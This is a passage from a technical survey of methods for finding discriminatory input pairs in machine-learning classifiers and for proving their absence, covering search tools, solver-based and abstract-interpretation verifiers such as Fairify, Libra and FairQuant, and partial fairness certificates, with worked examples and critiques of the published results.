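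The number of discriminatory inputs a search finds can also stay about the same when the violation rate differs a lot. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a network trained on the German credit data. Changing only sex produced violations for 14% of random inputs, and changing only age produced them for 42%. Aequitas found 1,671 discriminatory inputs for sex in an hour and 1,645 for age.

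The number of discriminatory pairs a tool finds is useful for comparing it with other tools on the same classifier with the same budget, and developers can retrain the classifier on the pairs. But a count such as 79,000 violations reveals very little about how often the classifier discriminates.

### Inputs that match no possible person

Because these searches change features one at a time, they can combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 6 and a marital status of "married". Changing the protected attribute can do the same, for example if the tester changes a married applicant's age from 40 to 6. A developer might reasonably object that the classifier's decision on such an input will never harm anyone.

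An impossible pair, such as two married six-year-olds, still disproves the claim that the classifier has no discriminatory pair anywhere in its input space. But it isn't evidence that the classifier would mistreat a real applicant, and a developer who retrains on thousands of such pairs may be correcting behavior that would never affect one.

The simplest reply is to add domain constraints, which are rules that exclude impossible inputs. Monjezi and colleagues suggest a rule that nobody below a certain age is married, and DICE already keeps ages within a valid range. Someone has to write such rules, though, and each one covers only the combinations that its author thought of. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) takes a different approach for symbolic programs, whose rules are explicit. When it changes the protected attribute, it also updates the unprotected features that depend on it. If the sex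 field changes, for instance, "husband" might become "wife". This makes the second person more believable, but the two inputs now differ in an unprotected feature as well, so the test has moved toward counterfactual fairness. (Random sampling is also still in use: for neural networks, the same work relies on an implementation of Themis.)

Xiao and colleagues instead try to generate realistic people from the start. Their tool, Latent Imitator, relies on a generative adversarial network, or GAN. This is a pair of neural networks, one of which learns to produce artificial records while the other learns to tell them from real ones. The first turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into a record that resembles the training data. Latent Imitator then works as follows:

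1. It generates a million artificial people and runs the classifier on them.
2. In the space of latent vectors, it fits a flat boundary between the people whom the classifier approves and those it refuses.
3. It moves each latent vector z straight to that boundary.
4. Since the flat boundary is only an approximation, it also tries a point a short distance to either side.
5. It turns these points back into records, changes the protected attribute and checks whether the decision flips.

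The move in step 3 takes a single calculation. If w is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary and b is a constant that fixes the boundary's position, the new point is

z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.

The method is fast because it doesn't search step by step. It needs query access to the classifier, including its scores, and enough real data to train the GAN. Training took 13 minutes on average. The results depend on the boundary as well as the GAN. On the census data, without the extra points from step 4, the method found an average of 56,637 discriminatory inputs with the fitted boundary and 8,418 with a randomly placed one.

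Xiao and colleagues ran each tool for an hour on the same neural networks. The table shows averages over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The last column measures how closely the generated inputs match the real data, both in individual features and in the relationships between pairs of features. A perfect match is 100%.

| Tool | Access needed | Discriminatory inputs found | Similarity to real data |
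|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | queries | 2,451 | 58% |
| ADF | weights | 7,987 | 69% |
| EIDIG | weights | 8,222 | 69% |
| NeuronFair | weights | 8,301 | 69% |
| Latent Imitator | queries and real data | 149,711 | 81% |

*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes the tools that use weights for often failing to produce natural inputs. These tools did better than Aequitas by this measure, and Latent Imitator did better still. But the score describes the inputs as a set, so a set that scores 81% can still contain unrealistic inputs, such as a married six-year-old, and the score doesn't show how many.

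Impossible inputs are a real defect of the search tools, but removing them doesn't eliminate the discrimination. Xiao and colleagues also tested this more directly by changing only the protected attribute in real records, and the violation rates were higher than for random inputs. On the census network, changing race flipped the decision for 7.1% of random inputs and 16.3% of real records. Changing age flipped it for 10.7% and 26.9%. The networks trained on credit, bank and medical data showed smaller differences in the same direction. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier findings that decision boundaries tend to run close to most of the real data, which would explain why decisions flip more often for real records.

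### Causally guided perturbation

Du and Chen observe that a protected attribute often affects a decision together with one particular unprotected feature. In the census data, for example, age is linked to marital status. Their framework, CausalFT, extends existing generators. It builds a causal graph (a diagram of which features influence which others) from the training data and picks the unprotected feature with the strongest direct link to the protected attribute. During the search it treats both features as protected, so the two members of a pair may differ in marital status as well as age, and it changes only the remaining features. After the search, it looks for new partners for inputs whose pairs don't meet the ordinary definition, and discards an input if no partner exists.

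To make the pairs more realistic, each feature must also stay within the range seen in the training data, such as 17 to 90 for age, and one member of each pair must be a real record from the test data.

Du and Chen combined CausalFT with six generators and tested them on four types of model and 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using three fairness measures. CausalFT improved the result in 1,209 of the 1,296 cases (93%), but the gains were often small. With sex as the protected attribute in the census data and a five-layer network, NeuronFair's share of hits rose from 32.5% to 36.1%, while EIDIG's fell from 30.8% to 30.1%. These are again shares of the generated inputs, so NeuronFair's rise reflects a better search of a network whose violation rate is unchanged. The two group measures have the same limitation, because Du and Chen calculate them on the generated inputs rather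 than on a population.

The rule about real records is hard to reconcile with the results. If one member of every pair is a real record, the other is the same record with a new protected value, so a tester could list all the pairs without a search. The German data contain 1,000 people, and 30% of them, or 300, serve as test records. With two sexes, those records and their counterparts make at most 600 inputs. But NeuronFair with CausalFT has a hit rate of 33.1% on 10,000 inputs generated for that dataset, or 3,310 hits. The rule can't have applied to all of them, so the 93% figure is evidence that the search is more productive, but only weak evidence that it is more realistic.

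### FairLint-DL

The most recent tool, *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026), tests for discrimination before the developer has trained a model. It is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a developer right-clicks on a dataset, the extension trains a small neural network on it, uses gradients to search that network for discriminatory inputs, and reports the results. The extension always has access to the weights because it trains the network itself. However, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge that the results may not hold for the model that the developer eventually uses.

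FairLint-DL flags a person if a severity measure based on DICE's exceeds 0.1 bits. It flagged 96.0% of the people sampled from the census data, 51.6% of those from a bank marketing dataset and 100% of those from the German credit data. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari take the census figure to mean that the network changes its prediction for nearly everyone when protected attributes change.

The published formula doesn't support that reading. It averages the predicted probabilities over all protected values, giving P̄(y) for each outcome y, and then computes

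−Σ P̄(y) × log₂ P̄(y).

This is the entropy of the average prediction, and it is high whenever the network's predictions are uncertain. If the network gives an applicant a 50% chance of approval regardless of sex, sex has no effect, but the formula still returns 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. The 0.1-bit threshold flags everyone whose average probability of approval is between about 1.3% and 98.7%. DICE's own measures avoid this problem because they are zero when every protected value leads to the same score. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions would also fix it.

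FairLint-DL also reports a ratio that does measure dependence on the protected attributes. For each person, it divides the lowest probability of a favorable prediction across the protected values by the highest. On the German data this ratio averages 0.94, and only 3.5% of people fall below 0.8, the threshold that US employment law uses for adverse impact. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari present the contrast between 100% and 3.5% as a disagreement between individual and group fairness. But both figures come from varying the protected attributes of one person at a time, so a simpler explanation is that the network is uncertain about almost everyone and the protected attributes make little difference. On the census data, 69.8% of people fall below 0.8, which is much better evidence of discrimination than the 96.0%.

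## Proving that a neural network has no discriminatory pair

A proof can rule out discriminatory pairs, which a search can't. For the simplest classifiers, the proof is short enough to do by hand.

Suppose a classifier adds up a score and approves everyone who scores zero or more. The score is a + v·p, where a is the total contribution of the unprotected features, p is a protected attribute with the value 0 or 1, and v is the weight on that attribute, which is positive. An applicant with p = 0 needs a ≥ 0 for approval, but the same applicant with p = 1 needs only a ≥ −v. The two decisions differ exactly when

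−v ≤ a < 0,

so the classifier has a discriminatory pair if and only if some valid input puts a in that range.

The loan rule has this form, with a = income − 50 and v = 5. The range −5 ≤ a < 0 gives the incomes from 45 to 49.

A positive weight on sex doesn't guarantee a pair. If the lender recorded incomes only in steps of ten, a would go straight from −10 to 0, and nobody would fall in the range. But if the unprotected features can take any value between their limits, a can take any value between its minimum and maximum, so those two numbers are enough to determine whether a pair exists.

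### Linear and kernel models

*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) turns the same idea into an optimization problem. Two scores with opposite signs have a negative product, so a solver searches for the two matching inputs whose scores have the lowest product. If that product isn't negative, no discriminatory pair exists. For linear scores, this method is sound and complete, although its worst-case running time is exponential.

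They also verified kernel models, whose decision boundaries can curve. In a polynomial kernel model, the score is a polynomial in the features. A radial basis function (RBF) model scores an applicant by closeness to training examples. For polynomial models, the method calculates only a lower bound on the difference between the two scores, so it can prove that no pair exists, but it can also end without an answer.

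John and colleagues trained six models on each of four datasets about credit, income and fraud. For half of the models, they masked the protected attribute by setting it to 0 in every training record.

| Four models of each type | Pair found | Proved to have no pair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, masked | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Polynomial | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Polynomial, masked | 0 | 2 | 2 |
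| RBF | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| RBF, masked | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If sex is 0 in every training record, a linear model learns no weight for it, so v is zero and the range from −v to 0 is empty, which explains the linear rows. Masking changed the accuracy of these models on new data by no more than two percentage points. However, it does not fix the problem in the postcode rule, where another feature carries the protected information.

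Masking failed for two of the RBF models, probably because every training record has the value 0. An applicant with any other value is farther from all of the records, which weakens their influence relative to the constant term in the score. The two RBF models that did get certificates fit their training data perfectly but classified only 70% and 56% of new cases correctly, so a certificate of fairness doesn't show that a classifier is useful.

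John and colleagues also ran Themis on the six German credit models, with 50,000 random samples each. Themis found no discriminatory pair in any of them, although the verifier had found pairs in two. The results don't conflict, because the pairs in those two models are rare. By the formula for clean samples, 50,000 draws without a violation put the violation rate below about 0.006%.

### Why the general problem is hard

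Even the linear case becomes hard when the features are yes-or-no answers. Suppose a scorecard awards a whole number of points for each "yes", plus one point for being of sex 1, and the lender approves everyone with more than T points. Changing an applicant's sex changes the decision only if the points for the other answers add up to exactly T. A verifier looking for a discriminatory pair therefore has to determine whether some subset of those point values adds up to T.

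This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. A scorecard with 60 questions has about 10¹⁸ combinations of answers. Some methods avoid trying most of them, and the problem is easy when the point values are small.

John and colleagues show that the problem is also NP-hard for polynomial scores of degree two or more. The problem can't be easier in general for neural networks than for scorecards, because a network can reproduce any scorecard exactly.

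NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however, and many practical cases are much easier. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, a common form of optimization problem, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware.

### Two copies of the same network

To verify a neural network, a common approach is to write down two copies of it with the same weights. Both copies receive the same unprotected features x, but one receives the protected value s and the other s′. If N is the network's score, the constraints are

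y = N(x, s), y′ = N(x, s′), s ≠ s′, y ≥ 0 and y′ < 0,

together with the permitted range of each feature. A solution is a discriminatory pair. If the constraints have no solution, no pair exists within those ranges. The program that looks for a solution is often an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once.

For the loan rule, the scores are y = income − 50 + 5s and y′ = income − 50 + 5s′. With s = 1 and s′ = 0, the constraints require an income of at least 45 and below 50, so the solver might return 47. With s = 0 and s′ = 1, they require an income of at least 50 and below 45, which is impossible. If the lender drops the preference for sex 1, y and y′ are always equal, so y can't be at least zero while y′ is below zero. The solver then reports that no solution exists, which certifies that the rule has no discriminatory pair.

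The encoding in *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) requires one score to be strictly above zero and the other strictly below, so it misses the pair at an income of 45, where the score for sex 1 is exactly zero. Scores of exactly zero are unlikely in a trained network, whose weights have many decimal places, but a hand-written scorecard could easily produce them.

The loan rule needs no neurons, so it doesn't show what makes networks harder. Each neuron in a typical network takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and then applies a function called ReLU:

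ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The neuron is off when z is negative and on when z is positive. Here is a loan network with one such neuron:

score = income − 50 + ReLU(income + 10s − 52).

The two copies contain one neuron each, so a solver must consider four cases. With s = 1 in the first copy and s′ = 0 in the second, it searches for an income that the first copy approves and the second refuses.

| Neuron for sex 1 | Neuron for sex 0 | Approval for sex 1 requires | Refusal for sex 0 requires | Result |
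|---|---|---|---|---|
| on (income above 42) | off (52 or less) | 46 or more | below 50 | pairs at 46 to 49 |
| on (above 42) | on (above 52) | 46 or more | below 51 | impossible |
| off (42 or less) | off (52 or less) | 50 or more | below 50 | impossible |
| off (42 or less) | on (above 52) | 50 or more | below 51 | impossible |

Within each case the network is linear and the constraints are simple. But every neuron can double the number of cases, so n neurons can create 2ⁿ cases, and two copies of the network can create 2²ⁿ. For 24 neurons, that is about 17 million cases in one copy and 280 trillion in both. Most combinations are impossible, like the one in the last row, which requires income to be both at most 42 and above 52. A good solver discards many of these early, but it still has to prove that they are impossible.

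A solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists is a certificate that the network has no discriminatory pair. If the solver runs out of time or memory first, the result is inconclusive. A certificate is harder to check than a counterexample because one must either trust the solver and the encoding or repeat the proof.

### How Fairify reduces the number of cases

Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, makes the solver's work easier by first removing neurons. It takes the permitted range of each feature from the training data and then works as follows:

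1. It cuts long feature ranges into pieces, which divides the input space into boxes.
2. For each box, it calculates bounds on every neuron's weighted sum and removes the neurons that can never be on.
3. It gives the two-copy problem for the smaller network to an SMT solver, with a time limit for each box.
4. If the solver runs out of time, it removes more neurons by a rule of thumb and tries again.

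Step 2 is sound pruning. For example, in the one-neuron loan network, the neuron's weighted sum is at most 39 + 10 − 52 = −3 for incomes from 0 to 39. The neuron is always off there, so removing it doesn't change the output. For incomes from 60 to 99, the weighted sum is at least 8, so the neuron is always on and the ReLU function has no effect. In both ranges, the solver doesn't need to check the on and off cases separately. The neuron can be either on or off only for incomes from 40 to 59.

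Interval arithmetic often gives looser bounds than necessary because it treats neurons as independent. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. One neuron has the weighted sum x₁ + 6x₂ and another has x₁ − 6x₂, so each can reach 14. The network subtracts a tenth of each neuron's output from 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. But the true minimum is −0.6, because the first neuron reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1. The error tends to grow from layer to layer, so Fairify also uses the solver on single neurons to show that more of them are always off.

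Step 4 is different because it can change the network's decisions, so a certificate obtained after it doesn't apply to the original network. Fairify runs 1,000 random inputs through the network, finds the neurons that never switch on, and removes those whose recorded values are small compared with the values of the other neurons. A neuron that stays off for all 1,000 inputs could still switch on for up to about 0.3% of inputs drawn the same way, at 95% confidence. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead of the original. They report no loss of accuracy, but two equally accurate networks can still make different decisions about some inputs.

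One counterexample in any box settles the question for the whole network. A certificate for the whole network requires a certificate for every box.

### What Fairify found

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks trained on bank marketing, German credit and US census data. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and models, and the rest came from earlier research. The largest has 300 hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output).

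| Method | Time limit per network | Networks decided | Counterexamples | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver alone | 30 hours | 1 of 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairify | 30 minutes | 19 of 25 | 19 | 0 |
| Fairify, smaller boxes | 1 hour | 3 of the other 6 | 3 | 0 |

Cutting the input space into boxes did better than the solver alone only when the network was also pruned. In the 30-minute runs, sound pruning removed an average of 11% to 96% of the neurons, depending on the network.

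This also explains why the number of neurons doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Fairify found a violation in the bank network with 300 hidden neurons, where sound pruning removed 91% of them. It resolved none of the nine boxes it tried in a census network with only 40 hidden neurons in four layers, where sound pruning removed 11%.

Some of the 22 counterexamples could come from networks that Fairify had altered by heuristic pruning. The published counts rule this out for 21 of them. Each of those networks has more boxes with violations than boxes that heuristic pruning helped to resolve, so at least one violation must come from a soundly pruned network. The exception is a census network with 45 hidden neurons, for which both counts are three. The paper doesn't report whether they are the same three boxes, so this result is less certain than the others until someone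 runs the inputs through the original network.

A yes-or-no verdict also hides large differences between networks. Fairify found violations in 195 of the 201 boxes for one German credit network and in only two for another, but both networks count as failures. Later tools report percentages or conditions instead.

Ordinary training helps explain the lack of certificates. It gives the protected attribute at least some influence on the network's output, so changing the attribute moves the decision boundary slightly. Among trillions of inputs, a few are likely to lie between the boundary's two positions. One of the counterexamples is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week.

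### Libra and abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation analyzes a program by running it on whole sets of inputs rather than one input at a time. The range-of-ten method for the loan rule was a simple example. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to neural networks in a tool called Libra, which makes two passes.

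The forward pass is quick and approximate. It divides the input space along the unprotected features only, so that each piece still contains every protected value, and calculates bounds on the neurons. If only one decision is possible in a piece, the piece can't contain a discriminatory pair and needs no further work. If the state of only a few neurons is uncertain, Libra passes the piece to the second stage. Otherwise, Libra divides the piece again, or leaves it out of the analysis if it has reached the minimum size the user set.

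The backward pass is slower but precise. It starts from each decision and works back through the layers to find all the inputs that lead to that decision. It then ignores the protected attribute and checks whether the input regions for different decisions overlap.

If sex is ignored, the loan rule can approve applicants with incomes of 45 or more and refuse applicants with incomes of up to 49. The discriminatory pairs are exactly where these ranges overlap, from 45 to 49.

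The backward pass still has to consider the uncertain neurons case by case, but the forward pass limits their number. Many pieces also share the same pattern of on and off neurons, so Libra can analyze those pieces together. Different processors can work on different patterns at the same time.

Libra describes where discrimination occurs more fully than a solver does, and if it runs out of time, it can still report which regions it has finished. But it describes regions instead of returning a specific pair, and Biswas and Rajan note that it can't check the version of individual fairness that allows small differences in unprotected features. Its backward pass can be exact for ReLU networks, but smooth functions such as the sigmoid require approximation.

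Libra's guarantee assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round each result, so the proof may not hold for the running program. Urban and colleagues point out that a guarantee for rounded arithmetic would need methods designed for it. Any verifier that uses real-number arithmetic in its proofs has the same problem. In practice, rounding matters only for inputs whose score is extremely close to the threshold.

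Urban and colleagues tested how well Libra scales to larger networks on census data, using 12 processor cores and a 13-hour limit. The table shows the best coverage for each network, where coverage is the share of the input space that Libra analyzed.

| Hidden neurons | Layers × neurons per layer | Input space analyzed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 100% | 56 minutes |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 99% | 1 hour 14 minutes |
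| 20 | 4 × 5 | 89% | over 13 hours |
| 40 | 4 × 10 | 37% | 11 hours 32 minutes |
| 45 | 9 × 5 | 50% | 3 hours 23 minutes |

Libra can handle much larger networks if the user asks about a small group of people. For a network with 1,280 hidden neurons, Libra took about seven minutes to cover 99.9% of a group that makes up 0.009% of the input space. When the group made up half of the input space or more, Libra ran out of time before the backward pass began.

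For the largest network, the forward pass alone certified every region that Libra covered, so the network makes the same decision about everyone in each region. This makes the results weaker than they sound, because Libra never had to show that decisions were independent of the protected attribute in a region with both approvals and refusals, which is the harder and more interesting case.

Urban and colleagues also tested whether fair training data produce a fair network. They copied the records of the largest age group in the German credit data for every other age group, so the new dataset contained no discriminatory pair. They then trained networks with 20 hidden neurons on this dataset, and Libra found age discrimination in all of them. For loans above €1,000, the median network discriminated in about 6.7% of the input space, compared with 23.4% for networks trained on deliberately biased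 data. Both figures may be too high, because Libra measures a box drawn around each biased region. Discrimination remained despite the fair data because training constrains a network only at the records in the training data.

Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs guarantees that no discriminatory pair exists, because the two copies then receive identical inputs. But another feature can stand in for the missing attribute, as postcode does in the postcode rule, so Urban and colleagues let the user mark that feature as protected too. If the user marks postcode as protected, every input of that rule belongs to a discriminatory pair.

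### The size of network that verifiers can decide

More recent verifiers handle much larger networks. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) replaces the SMT solver with interval calculations. For each box of inputs, it calculates one range of scores for each protected value. If both ranges are above the threshold or both are below it, the box has no discriminatory pair. If one is above and the other below, every input in the box belongs to a discriminatory pair. Otherwise, it splits the box along the feature that seems to affect the score most and tries again. Once the boxes are small enough, it also tests up to ten random inputs in each undecided box.

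These ranges are more precise than simple intervals because the tool tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. This avoids some of the errors in Ma and colleagues' example, where two neurons seemed able to reach their maximums at the same time.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, including the 25 from Fairify, and found a discriminatory pair in every one. For some of the 25 they chose a different protected attribute, such as sex instead of race for the census data, so their results don't simply confirm the earlier ones. The other seven networks predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the largest has 10,000 hidden neurons. Their tool analyzed it in 101 seconds on a computer with two processors. Fairify ran out of memory on the same network.

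However, the 10,000-neuron network has only six input features. A census network with 13 features and 128 hidden neurons took about four minutes, more than twice as long as the larger network. When there are few features, a verifier soon reaches boxes small enough to decide easily, even in a very large network, but the number of boxes can grow too quickly for this when there are many features.

Finding a discriminatory pair doesn't always require a special fairness tool. Kim and colleagues joined two copies of a network and gave the result to α-β-CROWN, a verifier designed for robustness, which found counterexamples within seconds. Joining the copies gets around the fact that robustness verifiers examine the area around one input at a time, which was Biswas and Rajan's reason for arguing that such verifiers can't check this property.

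All of these successes are refutations. Neither Fairify nor Kim and colleagues' tool certified any of the networks over its whole input space. One German credit network had 99.8% of its input space proved free of discriminatory pairs, but the remainder contained at least nine counterexamples. The published results therefore don't show how large a pair-free network these tools could certify. To certify a network, the verifier must check every box instead of stopping at the first counterexample.

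Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't removed this obstacle. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* describes PyFair, which can prove that no pair exists if it explores every path through the network, but there are usually too many paths. Ma and colleagues start from individuals whom a network treats unfairly and change the network's weights until they can prove that the discrimination is gone. Their proof covers each chosen individual under every protected value, and optionally small changes to the other features. They measured an average reduction in unfairness of about 93% over the whole input space, which is good evidence of improvement but not a proof.

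Zhang and Sun avoid the difficulty by starting with a network that is already fair. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same score, so it has no discriminatory pair, but it is useless and hard to train. They suggest starting with very small random weights and using a verifier such as Fairify to check that the untrained network is fair, which is much easier than verifying an accurate one. They then train it with a method that, according to their proof, never introduces a discriminatory pair, so the finished network needs no further verification. This helps a developer building a new classifier, but not a regulator assessing one that a bank already uses.

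## Proofs that cover part of the input space

Nearly every trained network discussed so far had a discriminatory pair, and Calzavara and colleagues cite a solver-based study that certified only two of 40 models. If nearly every classifier fails, a yes-or-no verdict doesn't help a lender choose between classifiers or see how much needs fixing.

Classifiers that pass verification may be useless. Zhang and Sun ran Fairify on six networks before training them, and it certified all six. The network for the census data was right 75.4% of the time, the same score as a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone.

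Verifiers can give more informative answers about part of the input space. A local certificate covers a given individual and everyone who counts as similar to that individual. A conditional certificate covers everyone who meets a stated condition. A quantified certificate gives a share of the input space that provably contains no member of a discriminatory pair. Verifiers can issue all three kinds of certificate for the loan rule.

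| Certificate | Example for the loan rule |
|---|---|
| Local | The applicant with an income of 30 and sex 0 would get the same decision with sex 1 |
| Conditional | Sex has no effect on the decision if income is below 45 or at least 50 |
| Quantified | At least 95% of inputs belong to no discriminatory pair |

The condition covers 190 of the 200 inputs, which gives the 95%. The percentage alone doesn't show which applicants are covered, so a reader can't work out the condition from it.

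### Certificates for one person at a time

A local certificate depends on which applicants count as similar. Suppose the regulator wants the loan rule to ignore sex and also income differences of up to 3. The applicant with an income of 30 still gets a certificate, because the rule refuses everyone with an income from 27 to 33. An applicant of sex 0 with an income of 52 does not get one, because the rule approves that applicant but would refuse the same person with an income of 49.

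Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, built a tool called LCIFR for cases where one organization prepares the data and another makes the decisions. It works as follows:

1. A regulator writes a rule for who counts as similar, such as "the same in every category except race, and with incomes at most α apart".
2. The data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a list of numbers. The training pushes similar people toward similar lists.
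3. For a given person x, the producer calculates the greatest distance between x's list and the list of anyone similar.
4. The bank, or whoever makes the decisions, proves that its classifier gives the same decision for every list within that distance of x's.

If f is the encoder, the distance in step 3 is

ε = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over all x′ similar to x,

where the distance between two lists is the largest gap between corresponding numbers. There can be infinitely many similar people, so LCIFR writes steps 3 and 4 as mixed-integer linear programs and leaves the search to a solver.

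The bank needs only x's list and ε, not the original record or the regulator's rule, but this makes the check less precise. The lists within ε of x's form a box, and parts of that box may correspond to nobody similar to x. If the classifier makes a different decision there, x gets no certificate, even if the classifier treats everyone similar to x alike. The share of people with certificates is therefore a lower bound on the share whom the classifier treats fairly. Ruoss and colleagues also warn that the method fails if the data producer is dishonest.

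*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) does the same for decision trees and random forests (collections of trees that vote). Its verifier draws a box around a person and everyone similar, then finds every leaf (end point of a tree) that an input in the box could reach. If all of these leaves give the same decision, the verifier issues a certificate for that person. For a forest, it has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and the number of combinations can be huge.

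Programs often store a category such as race as several yes-or-no features, one for each race. A box in which these features vary freely includes inputs with two races or none, and the forest's decision on such an input could block a certificate for a real person. Ranzato and colleagues prevent this by requiring exactly one of the features to be 1.

They also use the verifier during training. Their method, FATT, evolves decision trees over many generations and keeps those with both high accuracy and many certificates.

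The table compares the two approaches when people count as similar even if they differ in protected categories and slightly in numerical features. In the census data, for example, similar people's ages can differ by up to about four years. Each cell gives the share of the test set with a certificate, followed by the classifier's accuracy in brackets. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that makes the same decision about everyone.

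| Test data | Ordinary network | LCIFR | Ordinary forest | FATT tree | Same decision for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 47.5% (83.3%) | 97.6% (81.3%) | 77.5% (82.8%) | 95.2% (80.8%) | 75.4% |
| Reoffending | 30.9% (65.6%) | 75.6% (63.7%) | 30.9% (66.6%) | 86.0% (64.1%) | 55.6% |
| Crime in communities | 6.2% (84.4%) | 63.3% (81.5%) | 32.1% (81.0%) | 75.2% (79.5%) | 50.4% |
| German credit | 68.0% (76.0%) | 95.5% (70.0%) | 90.0% (76.5%) | 99.5% (72.0%) | 71.0% |
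| Patient health | 24.7% (80.7%) | 97.3% (80.7%) | 2.9% (85.3%) | 97.0% (77.9%) | 68.0% |

Training for fairness works on the crime data, where both methods more than double the share of inputs certified and remain about 30 percentage points more accurate than a constant decision. The German credit results are much less impressive. LCIFR's classifier is less accurate there than approving everyone, and the typical FATT tree has two leaves, so it tests a single condition. A classifier that hardly distinguishes between people can rarely treat similar people differently.

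Local certificates are quick to compute. LCIFR took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset, and the FATT trees took less than a tenth of a millisecond. A bank could therefore check each applicant at the time of the decision. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a general toolbox for verifying neural networks, reports that for two census networks it certified 87% to 89% of the people tested, in under a second each, when only the protected attribute could change. The share fell as the permitted differences in other features grew.

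For images, *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative model to produce the set of similar cases, so the certificate depends on how well that model captures similarity.

Even a perfect score on a test set doesn't prove that everyone else would pass. For the census data, changing only a person's sex didn't change the typical FATT tree's decision for any of the 15,060 people in the test set. By the formula for clean samples, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.02% of people from the same population would fail. This bound doesn't apply to a different population, and each new applicant still needs a separate certificate.

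### Conditions under which the protected attribute has no effect

A conditional certificate covers people whom nobody has checked individually. Calzavara and colleagues produce such certificates for decision trees and forests. After their verifier has enclosed all the discriminatory pairs in its boxes, a second algorithm searches for short logical conditions that no point in any box satisfies.

They illustrate the search with two features, x₁ and x₂, and two boxes:

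- Box A: 1 < x₁ ≤ 5 and 3 < x₂ ≤ 8
- Box B: 4 < x₁ ≤ 7 and 2 < x₂ ≤ 6

An input is outside box A if x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 5, x₂ ≤ 3 or x₂ > 8. It is outside box B if x₁ ≤ 4, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 or x₂ > 6. The algorithm checks each of these eight conditions against both boxes. Four of them (x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 8) rule out both boxes, so each is a certificate on its own. Each of the other four rules out only one box, so the algorithm combines them in pairs.

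| Combined condition | Result |
|---|---|
| x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6 | avoids both boxes |
| x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≤ 3 | avoids both boxes |
| x₁ > 5 and x₂ ≤ 3 | overlaps box B |
| x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ > 6 | overlaps box A |
| x₁ > 5 and x₁ ≤ 4 | impossible |
| x₂ ≤ 3 and x₂ > 6 | impossible |

The two new certificates and the four earlier ones cover everything outside the boxes. With more features and boxes, the algorithm goes on to combinations of three conditions, then four, and so on.

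The algorithm accepts a condition only after checking it against every box, so if a user stops the search at any point before it finishes, the conditions found so far are still sound but cover less of the input space. Calzavara and colleagues call the algorithm complete because, if the search runs to the end, the conditions cover every input outside the boxes.

That completeness is relative to the boxes. For the loan rule, the range-of-ten method flags incomes from 40 to 49, so the search would return "income below 40 or at least 50", which covers 90% of inputs. Further searching would not recover the incomes from 40 to 44, because they are inside the flagged box.

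Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on forests with sex as the protected attribute. The largest had 13 trees with a maximum depth of six. For the census forest of this size, combinations of at most four conditions covered more than 90% of the inputs outside the boxes. The German credit forest needed up to five conditions to reach about 80%, and a forest trained on patient data needed only two to cover nearly everything.

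The list of certificates can be very long, so they ranked the certificates by how many training records each covers. The top ten covered about 90% of the people in the census and patient test data. But the top 20 covered only about 30% of random inputs for the census forest, because the ranking favors conditions that fit typical people.

The highest-ranked certificate for German credit applies to people who have no checking account, have savings on record and have no other installment plans. For them, changing sex never changes the prediction. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that the savings give the forest enough information to decide without using sex. That may be right, but the proof doesn't show why the forest makes these decisions. Such a certificate can also hold because everyone who meets its condition gets the same decision, just as the loan rule refuses everyone with an income below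 45.

Searching for combinations of up to six conditions took about 30 minutes for the census forest, five minutes for German credit and 13 seconds for the patient data. The time grows exponentially with the number of conditions in a combination and the size of the forest. These forests were small compared with the default of 100 trees in the software library used to train them.

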